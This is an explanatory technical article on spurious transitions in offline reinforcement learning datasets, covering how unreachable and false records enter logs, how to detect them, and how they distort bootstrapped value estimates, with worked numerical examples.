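# Spurious Transitions in Offline Reinforcement Learning Data and How They Corrupt Value Estimates

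## What is a spurious transition in offline reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new state. It adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Usually the agent learns online, by trying actions and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers, the algorithm has to produce a decision rule using only a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes.

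Offline reinforcement learning is most clearly attractive where experiments are dangerous or expensive. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of hospital patients' treatment histories. Nobody would let a half-trained program choose treatments, but records of what physicians did already exist. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) add that a simulator often doesn't solve the problem, because patients, users and students are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately.

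A log of this kind consists of transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Some transitions can make the learned decision rule worse. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose log includes records of it sitting on a shelf. The robot could never get onto a shelf in real operation, but the learning algorithm cannot identify those records as irrelevant. It trains on them along with everything else, and they disturb its estimates of how good different states are. Che calls such records spurious data.

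### Policies, values and bootstrapping

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that produced the log is the behaviour policy, and it may be a person, an old controller or a mixture of several.

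Most of the methods at issue work by estimating a Q-function. For a policy $\pi$, it is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy, $Q^{\star}$, can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

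An analyst could in principle evaluate a policy without estimating this function, by averaging the rewards of episodes logged under another policy and giving more weight to those the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Jiang and Xie use an environment with a single state and two actions to show why this fails. Suppose the behaviour policy flips a coin at each step, and the policy under evaluation always picks the same action. After 20 steps, only about one logged episode in a million matches the policy under evaluation throughout. Yet the problem is trivial, since a handful of records of each action contain all there is to know. Value-based methods exploit this by working one transition at a time, which is why the single transition, rather than the episode, became the usual unit of data.

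The tool for doing so is the Bellman backup, which expresses the value of a pair through the value of what follows it:

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\big].$$

$Q^{\star}$ is the only function that this operation leaves unchanged. Any initial guess converges to $Q^{\star}$ under repeated exact backups, because each backup multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 backups remove at least 90% of that error.

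Offline, nobody knows $P$, so the algorithm replaces the exact backup with a regression. For each logged transition it computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a'),$$

and then fits a new $\hat{Q}$ to these targets. Suppose the robot rolls from the hall to the kitchen door for no reward, and the current estimate for the best action at the door is 10. The target for the hall is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. Nobody ever observed a 9. The number rests on another estimate, which in turn rests on others further on. This is bootstrapping, and it lets information about a distant reward travel back through the log one step at a time. Errors travel the same way.

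### What policies visit and what the log covers

The occupancy of a policy measures how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\, \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_h=s,\ a_h=a).$$

A state-action pair is reachable if at least one policy gives it an occupancy above zero. Because a policy can choose any available action in any state, a pair is unreachable exactly when its state is unreachable. Reachability also depends on where the agent starts. If the owner stored the cleaning robot on the shelf and switched it on there every morning, the same shelf records would be ordinary, useful data.

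Theorists write $\mu(s,a)$ for the share of the log that each pair takes up, and they measure the quality of the log by comparing $\mu$ with what policies visit. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient,

$$C = \sup_{\pi,\,h,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{\Pr^{\pi}(s_h=s,\ a_h=a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

the largest ratio between the probability that some policy is at a pair at some step and that pair's share of the data. If $C$ is 16, any pair that a policy visits with probability 0.16 at some step makes up at least 1% of the log. When the supremum runs over all policies and stays finite, the log has full coverage. Partial coverage requires a finite ratio for one good policy only.

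Full coverage is a demanding requirement. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy. A log spread evenly over all positions provides full coverage, but $C$ then grows with the number of positions, and so does the amount of data needed. Partial coverage is closer to practice. For example, a driving log covers what human drivers do.

Concentrability guarantees a minimum share of the data for each pair that policies visit, but it doesn't restrict what the rest of the data contains. An unreachable pair has a numerator of zero, so it can never set $C$. If a log has $C = 8$ and we double its size by adding only shelf records, every reachable pair's share halves and $C$ rises to 16. A theorist would still call that good coverage, although half the log describes a place where the robot will never be.

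Two further conditions concern the learner rather than the data. A robot that sees through a camera almost never encounters the same state twice, so it cannot keep a separate table entry for each state. Instead, it picks its estimate from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. Realizability means that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the optimal value function, $Q^{\star} \in \mathcal{F}$. All-policy realizability is a stronger condition, which requires $Q^{\pi} \in \mathcal{F}$ for every policy $\pi$.

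Ordinary supervised learning requires little more of the function class than realizability. Here the algorithm must also fit the targets it computes along the way, which are backups of inaccurate estimates. Bellman completeness ensures that it can, by requiring the backup of every function in the class to also be in the class, $\mathcal{T}\mathcal{F} \subseteq \mathcal{F}$. A class containing only $Q^{\star}$ is complete, because the backup leaves $Q^{\star}$ unchanged. Adding an arbitrary function $g$ keeps the class realizable but generally breaks completeness, because the backup of $g$ will generally be neither $g$ nor $Q^{\star}$. A bigger network therefore makes realizability more plausible but may not help with completeness.

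Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define success under such conditions. The number of transitions needed to learn a near-optimal policy should grow at most polynomially with $C$, the effective task length $1/(1-\gamma)$, the required precision $1/\varepsilon$ and the complexity of the function class $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. It should not depend on the number of states.

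### Unreachable transitions and false transitions

The word "spurious" covers two different defects, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The shelf records are unreachable transitions. If the robot drove forward while on the shelf and fell, the log is an accurate record of what happens when a robot on a shelf drives forward. The reward equals $R(s,a)$ and the next state comes from the true $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$, but $d^{\pi}(s,a) = 0$ for every policy $\pi$. Foster and colleagues use "spurious" to describe states like these, which no policy reaches.

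A false transition is a record whose reward or next state the environment would not have produced from the recorded state and action. For example, a faulty sensor may have logged a robot in the kitchen when it was in the hall, or somebody may have edited the reward. A wrongly recorded action also makes a transition false, because the logged next state resulted from a different action. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists logs with sensor, action or reward errors as a separate type of dataset, alongside expert and random logs. Transitions added to a dataset on purpose can also be false. Levine and colleagues describe methods that learn a model of the environment and add its synthetic transitions to the training data, and these transitions are false wherever the model is wrong.

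The two differ in what would happen if the environment were returned to the logged state and the logged action were repeated. A robot put back on the shelf would fall again, as it did in the log, but a robot put back in the hall would not jump to the kitchen. One record can also have both defects, for instance if the reward sensor failed while the robot was on the shelf.

A true record can do harm when a single function estimates the values of all states. It would do no harm in a table with a separate entry for each state, because no reachable state leads to the shelf, so no backup for a reachable state would use the shelf's value.

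The same distinction divides the research. The impossibility theorems that made spurious data a topic, beginning with the one by Foster and colleagues, assume that every record has true dynamics, while work on corrupted logs studies records that are wrong. Results from one need further argument before they apply to the other. Che's tutorial at one point describes spurious data more loosely, as transitions that upset value estimation and that the agent cannot distinguish from the rest, which would also fit a sensor fault. But the remedy it proposes, using only data from a policy that ran in the environment, addresses which transitions are in the dataset and does not fix sensor faults, since a robot with a broken sensor can follow an ordinary policy and still log false transitions.

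Foster and colleagues call the presence of unreachable states in the data strong over-coverage. In what they call weak over-coverage, policies can reach every state in the data, but the states they rarely reach are heavily overrepresented, which makes the data's proportions misleading.

### The opposite problem: actions missing from the log

Most work on offline reinforcement learning addresses a different problem, actions that the log does not contain. These cause trouble because the bootstrapping target takes a maximum over all actions $a'$ in the next state, including those that nobody took there. For these actions, $\hat{Q}$ is an extrapolation. Some extrapolations will be too high and some too low, but the maximum selects the high ones, and bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states.

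In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this problem extrapolation error and showed how severe it can be. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate the Q-function and another to choose actions. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned simultaneously from the same stream of transitions, differing only in that one of them chose the actions that produced it. The other did markedly worse in every trial. In another experiment, a DDPG agent failed to learn from a log of a million transitions collected by an already trained agent. It soon drifted towards actions that the trained agent had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

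When an online agent overestimates the value of an action, it tries the action, gets less reward than it expected, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the overestimate stays.

The shortage extends to states as well as actions. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result on imitation, where the learner is given the correct action for every logged state. If it errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ on those states, the best possible bound on its mistakes over $H$ steps grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can take it to states outside the log. If it can also get the correct actions for the states it visits, the bound grows only with $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1.

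*SMAC* (2026) sorts the usual remedies into three groups: training the policy to stay close to the logged actions, keeping unseen actions out of the bootstrapping target, and pessimism, which lowers the value estimates of actions outside the data. The problem persists. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied how tightly TD3+BC, a popular method from the first group, ties its policy to the logged actions. Its average score over nine simulated locomotion tasks was 66.6 in the range of tighter settings and 19.3 in the loosest range. This fits the standard account, in which a loosely tied policy chooses actions whose values are poorly estimated, though the scores alone do not prove that this was the cause.

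Unlike missing actions, which leave gaps in the log, spurious transitions are data that should not be in it. Each of the three defects affects the concentrability ratio differently.

| Defect | State-action pair | Logged outcome | Effect on the ratio for that pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing action | Reachable, but absent from the log | None | Infinite, so coverage fails visibly |
| Unreachable transition | In the log, but no policy gets there | True | Zero, so it never sets $C$ |
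| False reward or next state | In the log, often reachable | Wrong | None, since the ratio ignores outcomes |

The remedies for missing actions do not automatically work for spurious transitions either. Che explains that pessimism, in its simplest form, subtracts a penalty roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the log. A pair with a hundred records therefore gets about a tenth of the penalty of a pair with one. If somebody logged the shelf thoroughly, a pessimistic learner will treat it as well known and penalize it only slightly.

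### Three formats for the data

Whether a log can contain unreachable transitions depends on how it was collected. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) describes three formats.

General data consist of separate transitions. For each step $h$ of the task, a state-action pair comes from an arbitrary distribution $\mu_h$, and the environment supplies the reward and the next state. There need not be any policy that could produce $\mu_h$. Che calls this format "oracle-generated", as if an oracle could place the agent in any state. The shelf fits this format.

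Admissible data are also separate transitions, but their distribution must match the occupancy of an actual policy $\pi_b$ at every step, so that $\mu_h(s,a) = d_h^{\pi_b}(s,a)$, where $d_h^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi_b$ visits $(s,a)$ at step $h$. This rules out the shelf, as long as $\pi_b$ started where the deployed robot will start.

Trajectory data keep each episode whole and in order. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024), every trajectory runs from the initial state to the terminal state under a single data-collection policy. The learner does not know this policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state.

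Anyone with trajectories can cut them into admissible transitions, but, as Jia and colleagues note, separate transitions cannot be reassembled into trajectories. In the theoretical model, each transition is drawn independently, and with a very large number of states, hardly any state appears twice. If a transition ends at a kitchen door, for example, the data contains no second transition showing what happened next in that episode.

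Papers disagree about one boundary case. Foster and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for data they call admissible, a term they use to include mixtures of distributions from different steps. Jia and colleagues do not accept that such mixtures are admissible. The distribution in the proof draws half its transitions from the first step of an episode and half from the second, and includes nothing later. The disagreement matters because the proof relies on the later steps staying hidden. If the cleaning robot gets its reward only on returning to the dock, a log of the first two moves of every run is unlikely to show how it earns that reward, even though a real policy made those moves.

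Che uses "policy-induced" only for complete trajectories, but the phrase could also describe any other data collected by running a policy, including transitions that were shuffled and stored separately. The difference matters because Che's recommendation to use policy-induced data rests on a theorem about whole trajectories.

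## How do spurious transitions enter a dataset, and which can be caught by inspection?

Spurious transitions mostly get into logs through ordinary handling, such as resetting a simulator, joining files without marking where one run ends, or merging data from two robots that use different units. These faults leave different traces, so a check that catches one may miss another.

| Origin | Defect | Check most likely to expose it |
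| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator resets to arbitrary states | Unreachable, if no policy can get there from the deployment start | Forward search from known start states |
| Unmarked joins between episodes | False next state | Episode identifiers, end markers, jumps too large for one step |
| Columns out of step | False action or reward | Time offset between command and motion |
| Merged logs from different machines | False for the deployed machine, sometimes also unreachable | Units, reference frames, a dynamics model of the deployed machine |
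| States estimated from noisy sensors | False state or next state | Physical limits, independent measurements |
| Generated or stitched transitions | False where the model or the join is wrong; what follows may be unreachable | Replay in the true simulator, a learned dynamics model |

### Simulators that can start anywhere

In a simulator, a researcher can start a cleaning robot in any state by writing that state into memory, which makes it easy to collect data on rare situations. The simulator computes what follows correctly, so none of the resulting transitions are false. But they are unreachable if the deployed robot can't get to those states from where its owner left it.

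An easy first check is to compare the first states of the logged episodes with the states in which the deployed agent will start. These differ in AntMaze, a task from the widely used public benchmark D4RL in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. *Planning Transformer* (2024) explains that the "diverse" AntMaze logs contain runs between random starts and goals, while every test run starts at the bottom left of the maze and aims for the top right. This mismatch is closer to weak over-coverage than to unreachable data, since a robot that can walk may well get from the bottom left to the other corridors. Logged states would be unreachable if, for example, a run started in a sealed-off room.

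AntMaze also has a mismatch in its rewards. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that the logged rewards are based on a new random goal in each episode, but a bug makes the test environment use the same goal every time. The best policy according to the log is to sweep quickly through all the candidate goals, but in the test environment it is to walk straight to the only goal. Logged rewards at any other location are therefore false for the test environment. A good benchmark score is poor evidence that the log matches the environment, because current algorithms struggled to achieve meaningful performance once the environment was changed to pick random goals, as in the log. *Planning Transformer* also found higher scores with the goal fixed in one corner than with random goals, and attributed this to the robot's bias towards that corner.

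### Episodes joined end to end

Many logs are one long table in which each row holds a state, an action and a reward. The program that loads the table takes the next state from the row below. This works except in the last row of an episode, because the row below it belongs to a different run. If nothing marks the boundary, the loader joins two real, reachable states into a transition that never happened, such as the cleaning robot jumping from the kitchen to its dock in a single step.

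The standard protection is a marker $d$ in the bootstrapping target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1-d_{t+1})\,V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $d_{t+1}=1$ if the next state ends the task and $V$ is the estimated value of a state. With $d_{t+1}=1$, the second term disappears and it no longer matters what the next row contains. The textbook includes a small test for this: on every terminal transition, the target must equal the immediate reward. Mistakes of this sort are common enough that *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), a catalogue of programming errors, has a separate category for ending or restarting an episode incorrectly.

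The Farama Foundation, which maintains D4RL, describes a `terminals` column for runs that end because of an event such as a fall, and a `timeouts` column for runs that reach the maximum length. D4RL needs both because a robot that has fallen will collect no more reward, while one that ran out of time could have continued. In the second case, the learner should still bootstrap from the state that followed, but the next row in the dataset doesn't contain that state. By default, D4RL's helper function for Q-learning avoids the problem by discarding the last step of each run.

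This depends on the markers being present. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.datasets.d4rl*, an alternative loader for the same files, warns that D4RL's formatting can be inconsistent, that timeout markers may be absent, and that in some datasets end markers do not coincide with the ends of trajectories. Where a file has no next states, the loader builds them by shifting the table one row, then replaces the next state with zeros wherever it finds an end marker. This removes the false jump, but the loader counts a timeout as an end marker by default, so a learner that correctly bootstraps after a timeout will do so from an all-zero state.

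Other users have had the same difficulty. In February 2024, someone asked on the Farama Foundation's issue list how the D4RL data split into trajectories. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used D4RL's "medium-expert" logs, which contain data from a mediocre policy followed by data from an expert one. The logs had no episode divisions or policy labels, so the researchers cut the million rows into episodes themselves and estimated where the expert data began, with a possible error of up to five episodes, or about 5,000 rows. TensorFlow's copy of D4RL's ant data had no last-step marker until version 1.1.0, and version 1.2.0 changed the data again to account for the next observation.

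Some end-of-episode markers fall within a continuous run. The Farama Foundation is rebuilding D4RL's datasets in a new collection called Minari. Its *Point Maze* page explains that one of these datasets is a single continuous run, which the creators cut into episodes wherever the agent reached a goal. The row after each cut shows what happened next, so a loader that breaks the data there discards true transitions.

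Episode identifiers can also be unreliable. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset of people playing Minecraft, was recorded with software that splits sessions into five-minute files. *BEDD* reports that some episodes share a file ID and that a few are missing their first five minutes. It provides the number of steps in each episode so that users can find the true boundaries.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured the harm from unmarked joins between episodes in one published log of a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal D. The file contains 10,000 rows, and its end-of-episode column is zero throughout. Singh noticed that in ten rows every joint speed and every command was exactly zero, which a trained controller would not produce. These rows were resets, so the file held ten episodes. The published training code cuts the file into overlapping windows of 40 rows, and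 352 of the 9,961 windows (3.5%) crossed a join. Singh trained models with and without those windows. In 32 comparisons, the model trained with them was never worse, and in nine it was better, perhaps because a little noise discouraged overfitting.

I don't find this very reassuring for value estimation, because these models predicted the robot's motion and did not bootstrap from estimated values.

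The damage also depends on whether a method reads windows or single transitions. Each of the nine joins spoils about 39 windows, whereas a method that reads single transitions would have read only nine false records in the whole file.

The obvious way to find joins is to check whether the next state in each row equals the state in the following row. This works if the collector recorded next states separately. If a loader instead copied each next state from the following row, the two always match, even at joins. The inspector then has to look for other signs, such as rows of exact zeros, episodes of implausible length, or a change of position too large for one step.

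Cleaning a log can create spurious transitions. If a filter deletes a faulty row and closes the gap, the rows on either side look like consecutive steps. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, therefore recommends that loaders preserve the gaps instead of joining nonadjacent frames into artificial trajectories.

### Columns out of step

A misaligned column can make almost every record false, whereas a join affects only a few rows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples of misalignment: pairing a reward with the wrong time step, and pairing a next state with the wrong action. A program with either error usually runs without crashing but learns less well.

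The ANYmal D release had an error of this kind in its evaluation code. Each row holds the command that produced the state in the same row, but the code used the command from the row before. A companion report, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), found that this error raised the released model's prediction error by 55% one step ahead and by 37% at 32 steps. At 100 steps, the difference was too uncertain to tell whether prediction error had increased.

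An inspector can detect misalignment between logged commands and movements by shifting one series in time until it best matches the other. On ANYmal D, the joint commands lead the joint angles by four steps, or 80 milliseconds, as expected from a controller with a short delay. A movement that comes before its own command points to a fault in the log. *EWAM* (2026), which assembled about 1,800 hours of robot data, found such cases. Most of the datasets it inspected had some degree of misalignment, sudden numerical jumps or anomalous values.

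### Logs merged from different machines

Suppose the owner of a new cleaning robot adds an older model's log to the training data. A command that turns the new robot 15 degrees turned the old one only 10, so the old records of that command, though accurate when they were made, are wrong for the new robot. If the old robot was also flat enough to drive under the sofa, its records from there describe positions that the taller new robot can't reach.

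Research groups now merge robot data on a large scale, mostly to train models that imitate or predict. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that two action vectors of equal length can differ in physical meaning, reference frame or control frequency, and that rescaling the numbers does not fix this. For example, one log may record measured positions relative to the robot's base 15 times a second, while another records commanded movements relative to a camera 10 times a second. Good metadata make this mismatch detectable but don't prevent it.

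*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) lists the faults its checks found in three public sources. RoboChallenge had camera images out of step with the actions. RoboMIND had poses of all zeros, duplicated states and actions, and control delays. AgiBot World Beta had gaps in the action stream, inconsistent gripper units and a delay of about one second. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) describes a review in which staff checked the video of each remaining trajectory against twelve criteria, including unintended contact and irregular motion. But reviewers can spot visible errors in a video, such as a dropped cup, far more easily than duplicated values in the recorded data.

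Automatic checks use the logged numbers. *UniWAM* (2026) calculates the position of the robot's hand from the joint angles and compares it with the logged position. *AtomEgo* (2026) flags a frame for sudden change only if it deviates greatly from the smoothed series and also has abnormal acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), so ordinary fast movements pass. This test, together with tests of timing and direction, removed 12% of the data, reducing it from 3,033 hours to 2,659.

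*Data Pyramid* excluded only 1.3% of 10,208 hours. The two figures don't show which collection was cleaner, because *AtomEgo* looks for faulty episodes while *Data Pyramid* masks individual frames, and their tests differ. *Data Pyramid* warns that its exclusion rate is not evidence of better policies or that all defects were removed. *SCAP* (2026) removed over 2,400 hours that lacked hand data and about 2,000 more that it could not validate, but it cautions that its checks do not certify every field in the remaining data.

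### States estimated from sensors

In a driving log, software usually estimates the positions of other cars from sensor readings, and it makes mistakes. *Nocturne* (2022), a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic, found that labelling errors make about 3% of vehicles in its data cross a road edge that no car could cross. Another 2% begin in a collision, mostly in car parks where a vehicle slightly overlaps a neighbour or the edge of its space.

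Checking against physical limits catches some of these errors. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) gives acceleration limits for a mid-size SUV of 10 m/s² sideways and −12 to 8 m/s² along the direction of travel. The paper uses them to test predictions, but they apply equally to logged motion. The test is very sensitive to small errors in position. If a log has ten readings a second, the acceleration at each reading can be estimated by adding the positions just before and after it, subtracting twice its own position, and dividing by the square of the 0.1-second time step. A single position recorded 10 centimetres too far forward therefore produces an error of 2 × 0.1 / 0.1² = 20 m/s² at that reading, and a car moving at constant speed would appear to brake at 20 m/s², well beyond the 12 m/s² limit.

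It is hard to decide what to do with a flagged record, because its error may be small. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), only 84.3% of the training trajectories for the cut-through manoeuvre passed all the physical tests. Discarding the failures would remove nearly a sixth of these trajectories, although many of the failures may be wrong by only a few centimetres.

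Strange records can also be accurate. *Nocturne* contains cars that stop in the middle of a motorway. Human drivers did this, often because of a queue that the recording vehicle's sensors could not see. A filter that removed implausible behaviour would delete these records.

Smoothing can cause the reverse problem by making a false record plausible. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared Waymo's public driving data with separately collected recordings of robotaxis in Phoenix. Only this comparison revealed that the Waymo data contained too few short gaps between cars and too little sharp braking. The study did not isolate a cause, but it advises researchers to consider smoothing as a possible one. If smoothing is responsible, some of the logged braking is gentler than what happened, and it will pass any test of physical limits.

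### Generated and stitched transitions

Synthetic transitions are false wherever the model that generated them is wrong. One bad prediction can also put the rest of a generated trajectory in states that no policy could reach, even if every later step is correct.

Generators tend to do worst where they had little training data. In the driving study, generated trajectories for five of the six manoeuvres passed the physical tests at rates within five percentage points of the training data. For the sixth, the cut-through, which was rare in training, the share of trajectories with acceptable sideways jerk fell from 98.3% in the training data to 76.6% in the generated data.

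Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a filter for generated data. Their system, LaMA-DT, fine-tunes a language model on logged trajectories and descriptions of the tasks. Starting from a real state and action, the model generates several candidate trajectories. The filter gives each candidate $\tilde\tau$ six scores, averages them and keeps the candidates with the highest averages. One score tests the dynamics:

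$$S_{O_1}(\tilde{\tau}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p_{O_1}(s_{t+1}\mid \mathbf{p}, s_t, a_t).$$

One score is the average log-probability that the model gives to each next state, given the task description $\mathbf{p}$, the current state and the action, so an implausible jump lowers it. The other scores assess the whole trajectory. One measures how well the model can reconstruct a missing middle section. Three measure the probability of the full sequence, given its beginning, its end, or the task description with an expected reward. The last measures how well the task description fits the trajectory, so a cheetah that runs backwards in a forward task should score badly.

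The filter worked well on Cheetah-dir, a task in which a simulated cheetah must run in a given direction. It reduced the mean squared error of the generated dynamics from 0.0089 to 0.0031, and LaMA-DT's policy scored 937.8 when trained on the filtered data, against 883.1 without the filter. LaMA-DT outscored HarmoDT, a rival method that scored 926.3, only when it used the filter. Filtering also raised the score on Ant-dir, a similar task with a four-legged robot, from 285.8 to 328.5.

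Besides removing false transitions, the filter brought the generated states closer to the distribution of real ones and selected for agreement with the task, so the whole gain should not be credited to the removal. The experiment also does not measure damage to value estimates, because LaMA-DT's policy learns by imitating actions and never bootstraps.

The filter can miss bad trajectories for two reasons. The same language model generates and scores the trajectories, so it can assign a high probability to an error it makes consistently. The filter also ranks candidates instead of applying a fixed standard, so it keeps some even when all of them are bad.

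Stitching joins the start of one logged trajectory to the end of another, without a generative model. If both trajectories pass through exactly the same state, every transition in the result is true, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. But exact matches hardly ever occur in a log of camera images. A method that accepts near matches inserts a small jump at each join, and an inspector can compare its size with how far the robot normally moves in one step.

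### Correct dynamics in unreachable states

The most general check for false transitions is a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state and flags records that differ too much from the prediction. The threshold is hard to set. Singh examined a version of the ANYmal D model that estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among five predictors. This disagreement ranked prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, against 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. An inspector could use such a model to sort records from most to least suspicious, but a cut-off at one standard deviation would have flagged about 95% of true outcomes.

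Finding unreachable transitions requires a different procedure, a forward search that begins with the known start states, adds every state that some action can lead to, and continues until nothing new appears. For driving data, a road map makes this practical. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat lanes as points in a network, use a car's position and heading to identify which lanes it could be in, and search for the lanes it can reach from there. They use the result to keep predicted paths on the road, but the same search could flag a logged car in a lane it had no route to.

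The cleaning robot has no such map. Its owner could search the log for paths from the dock by linking each state to the states recorded immediately after it, but this works only if states recur. A state with no logged path from the dock may be unreachable, or the log may lack a transition that leads there. False transitions can also mislead the search. For example, if one run ends in the hall and the next begins on the shelf, an unmarked boundary between the runs makes the shelf appear to be one step from the hall.

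Checking the shelf records against even a perfect dynamics model would reveal no errors, because their dynamics are correct. Successive rows are consistent with each other, and the robot's fall stays within every physical limit. To recognize these records as unreachable, an inspector has to know where the robot starts and that nothing in the house will lift it onto a shelf.

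## How does a spurious transition change the value of a state the agent does visit?

In a simple example, an agent starts in state A and has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the episode. The other action, "go", gives no reward and leads to state B, where the only action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The log also contains records from a third state, U, where the only action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. No sequence of actions from A leads to U. With a discount factor of 0.9, "go" is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent should choose the safe action.

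Every record in this log is true. A learner with a separate table entry for each state sets the entry for B to 1 and the entry for U to 10, then computes the value of "go" using only B's entry.

### One value for two states

Now suppose the function class can't tell B from U and gives both the same value $v$. This could happen to the cleaning robot if its camera returned nearly the same picture from the shelf as from the kitchen floor. Let the log hold nine records from B for each record from U. Least-squares regression picks the $v$ that minimizes $9(v-1)^2+(v-10)^2$, which is the average of the ten rewards:

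$$v = \frac{9 \times 1 + 1 \times 10}{10} = 1.9.$$

The backup then values "go" at 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 because of an accurate record of a state the agent will never visit. Since 1.71 is more than 1.5, the agent chooses "go" and gets a discounted return of 0.9 when it could have had 1.5.

More data of the same kind would not help, because 9,000 records from B and 1,000 from U have the same average as a smaller dataset with the same proportions. The shared value is $1+9p$, where $p$ is U's share of the records from the two states. The choice flips once $0.9(1+9p)$ exceeds 1.5, which happens when $p$ passes 7.4%. A smaller share is enough if U's reward is larger. At a 1% share, a reward of 68 would flip the choice.

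The error can also make an action look worse than it is. If the reward were 0 for U and 0.85 for the safe action, the shared value would be 0.9 and the estimated value of "go" would be only 0.81. The agent would then choose the safe action even though "go" is better.

This example violates realizability because no function in the class can give both true values, 1 at B and 10 at U. A finer class, with one parameter for each state, would eliminate the problem here, although the impossibility theorems show that realizability does not protect against unreachable data in general. Even the coarse class contains a function, $v = 1$, that is correct at every state the agent can reach. The regression does not select it because its prediction is off by 9 on every U record, and the log contains nothing to show that those errors are unimportant.

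Neural networks usually share values only partly. The simplest case to calculate is a linear estimate $\hat{Q}(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state and $w$ a list of learned weights. One training step on a U record with error $\delta$ and step size $\alpha$ changes the estimate at B by

$$\Delta \hat{Q}(B) = \alpha\,\delta\;\phi(U)\cdot\phi(B).$$

In a table, the two states have no features in common, so their dot product is zero and the estimate at B does not change. If both feature vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and an error of 9 raise the estimate at B by 0.45. Later records from B pull it back down. As long as the features of B and U are not proportional, some weights fit both states exactly, and the disturbance can fade with training. If the features are identical, as in the coarse class above, the disturbance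 is permanent.

### A false arrival

Go back to the table, with separate entries for B and U, and suppose that a fault makes one in ten "go" records end in U instead of B. The regression for "go" averages its targets:

$$0.9 \times (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10) = 1.71.$$

The number and the wrong choice are the same as before, but here the error enters through the backup itself, because the recorded dynamics are wrong. A table was immune to the harm that unreachable data did through shared parameters, but it offers no protection against false data. A larger network wouldn't help either, because a table can already represent every value exactly.

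The false records also give the true records from U an influence they didn't have before. Deleting the U records would not solve this, because U's table entry would then have no data to update it and would keep its initial value. An initial value of 0 would make "go" worth 0.81, and one of 20 would make it worth 2.61.

### Hallucinated values

Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, studied backups that use values like this last one, which no real record ever corrects. They worked with Dyna, a family of methods that train the value function on both real transitions and transitions from a learned model of the environment. A hallucinated state is one that the model produces but the agent can never reach, often because it doesn't exist. Their hallucinated value hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated states makes it harder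 to learn a good policy. The hypothesis is worded to cover all simulated states, but the mechanism they describe involves only hallucinated ones.

Dyna agents learn online, but trying the action does not correct an overestimate that comes from a hallucinated state. The agent can repeatedly head for that state without arriving, so it never receives a reward there that would lower the estimate.

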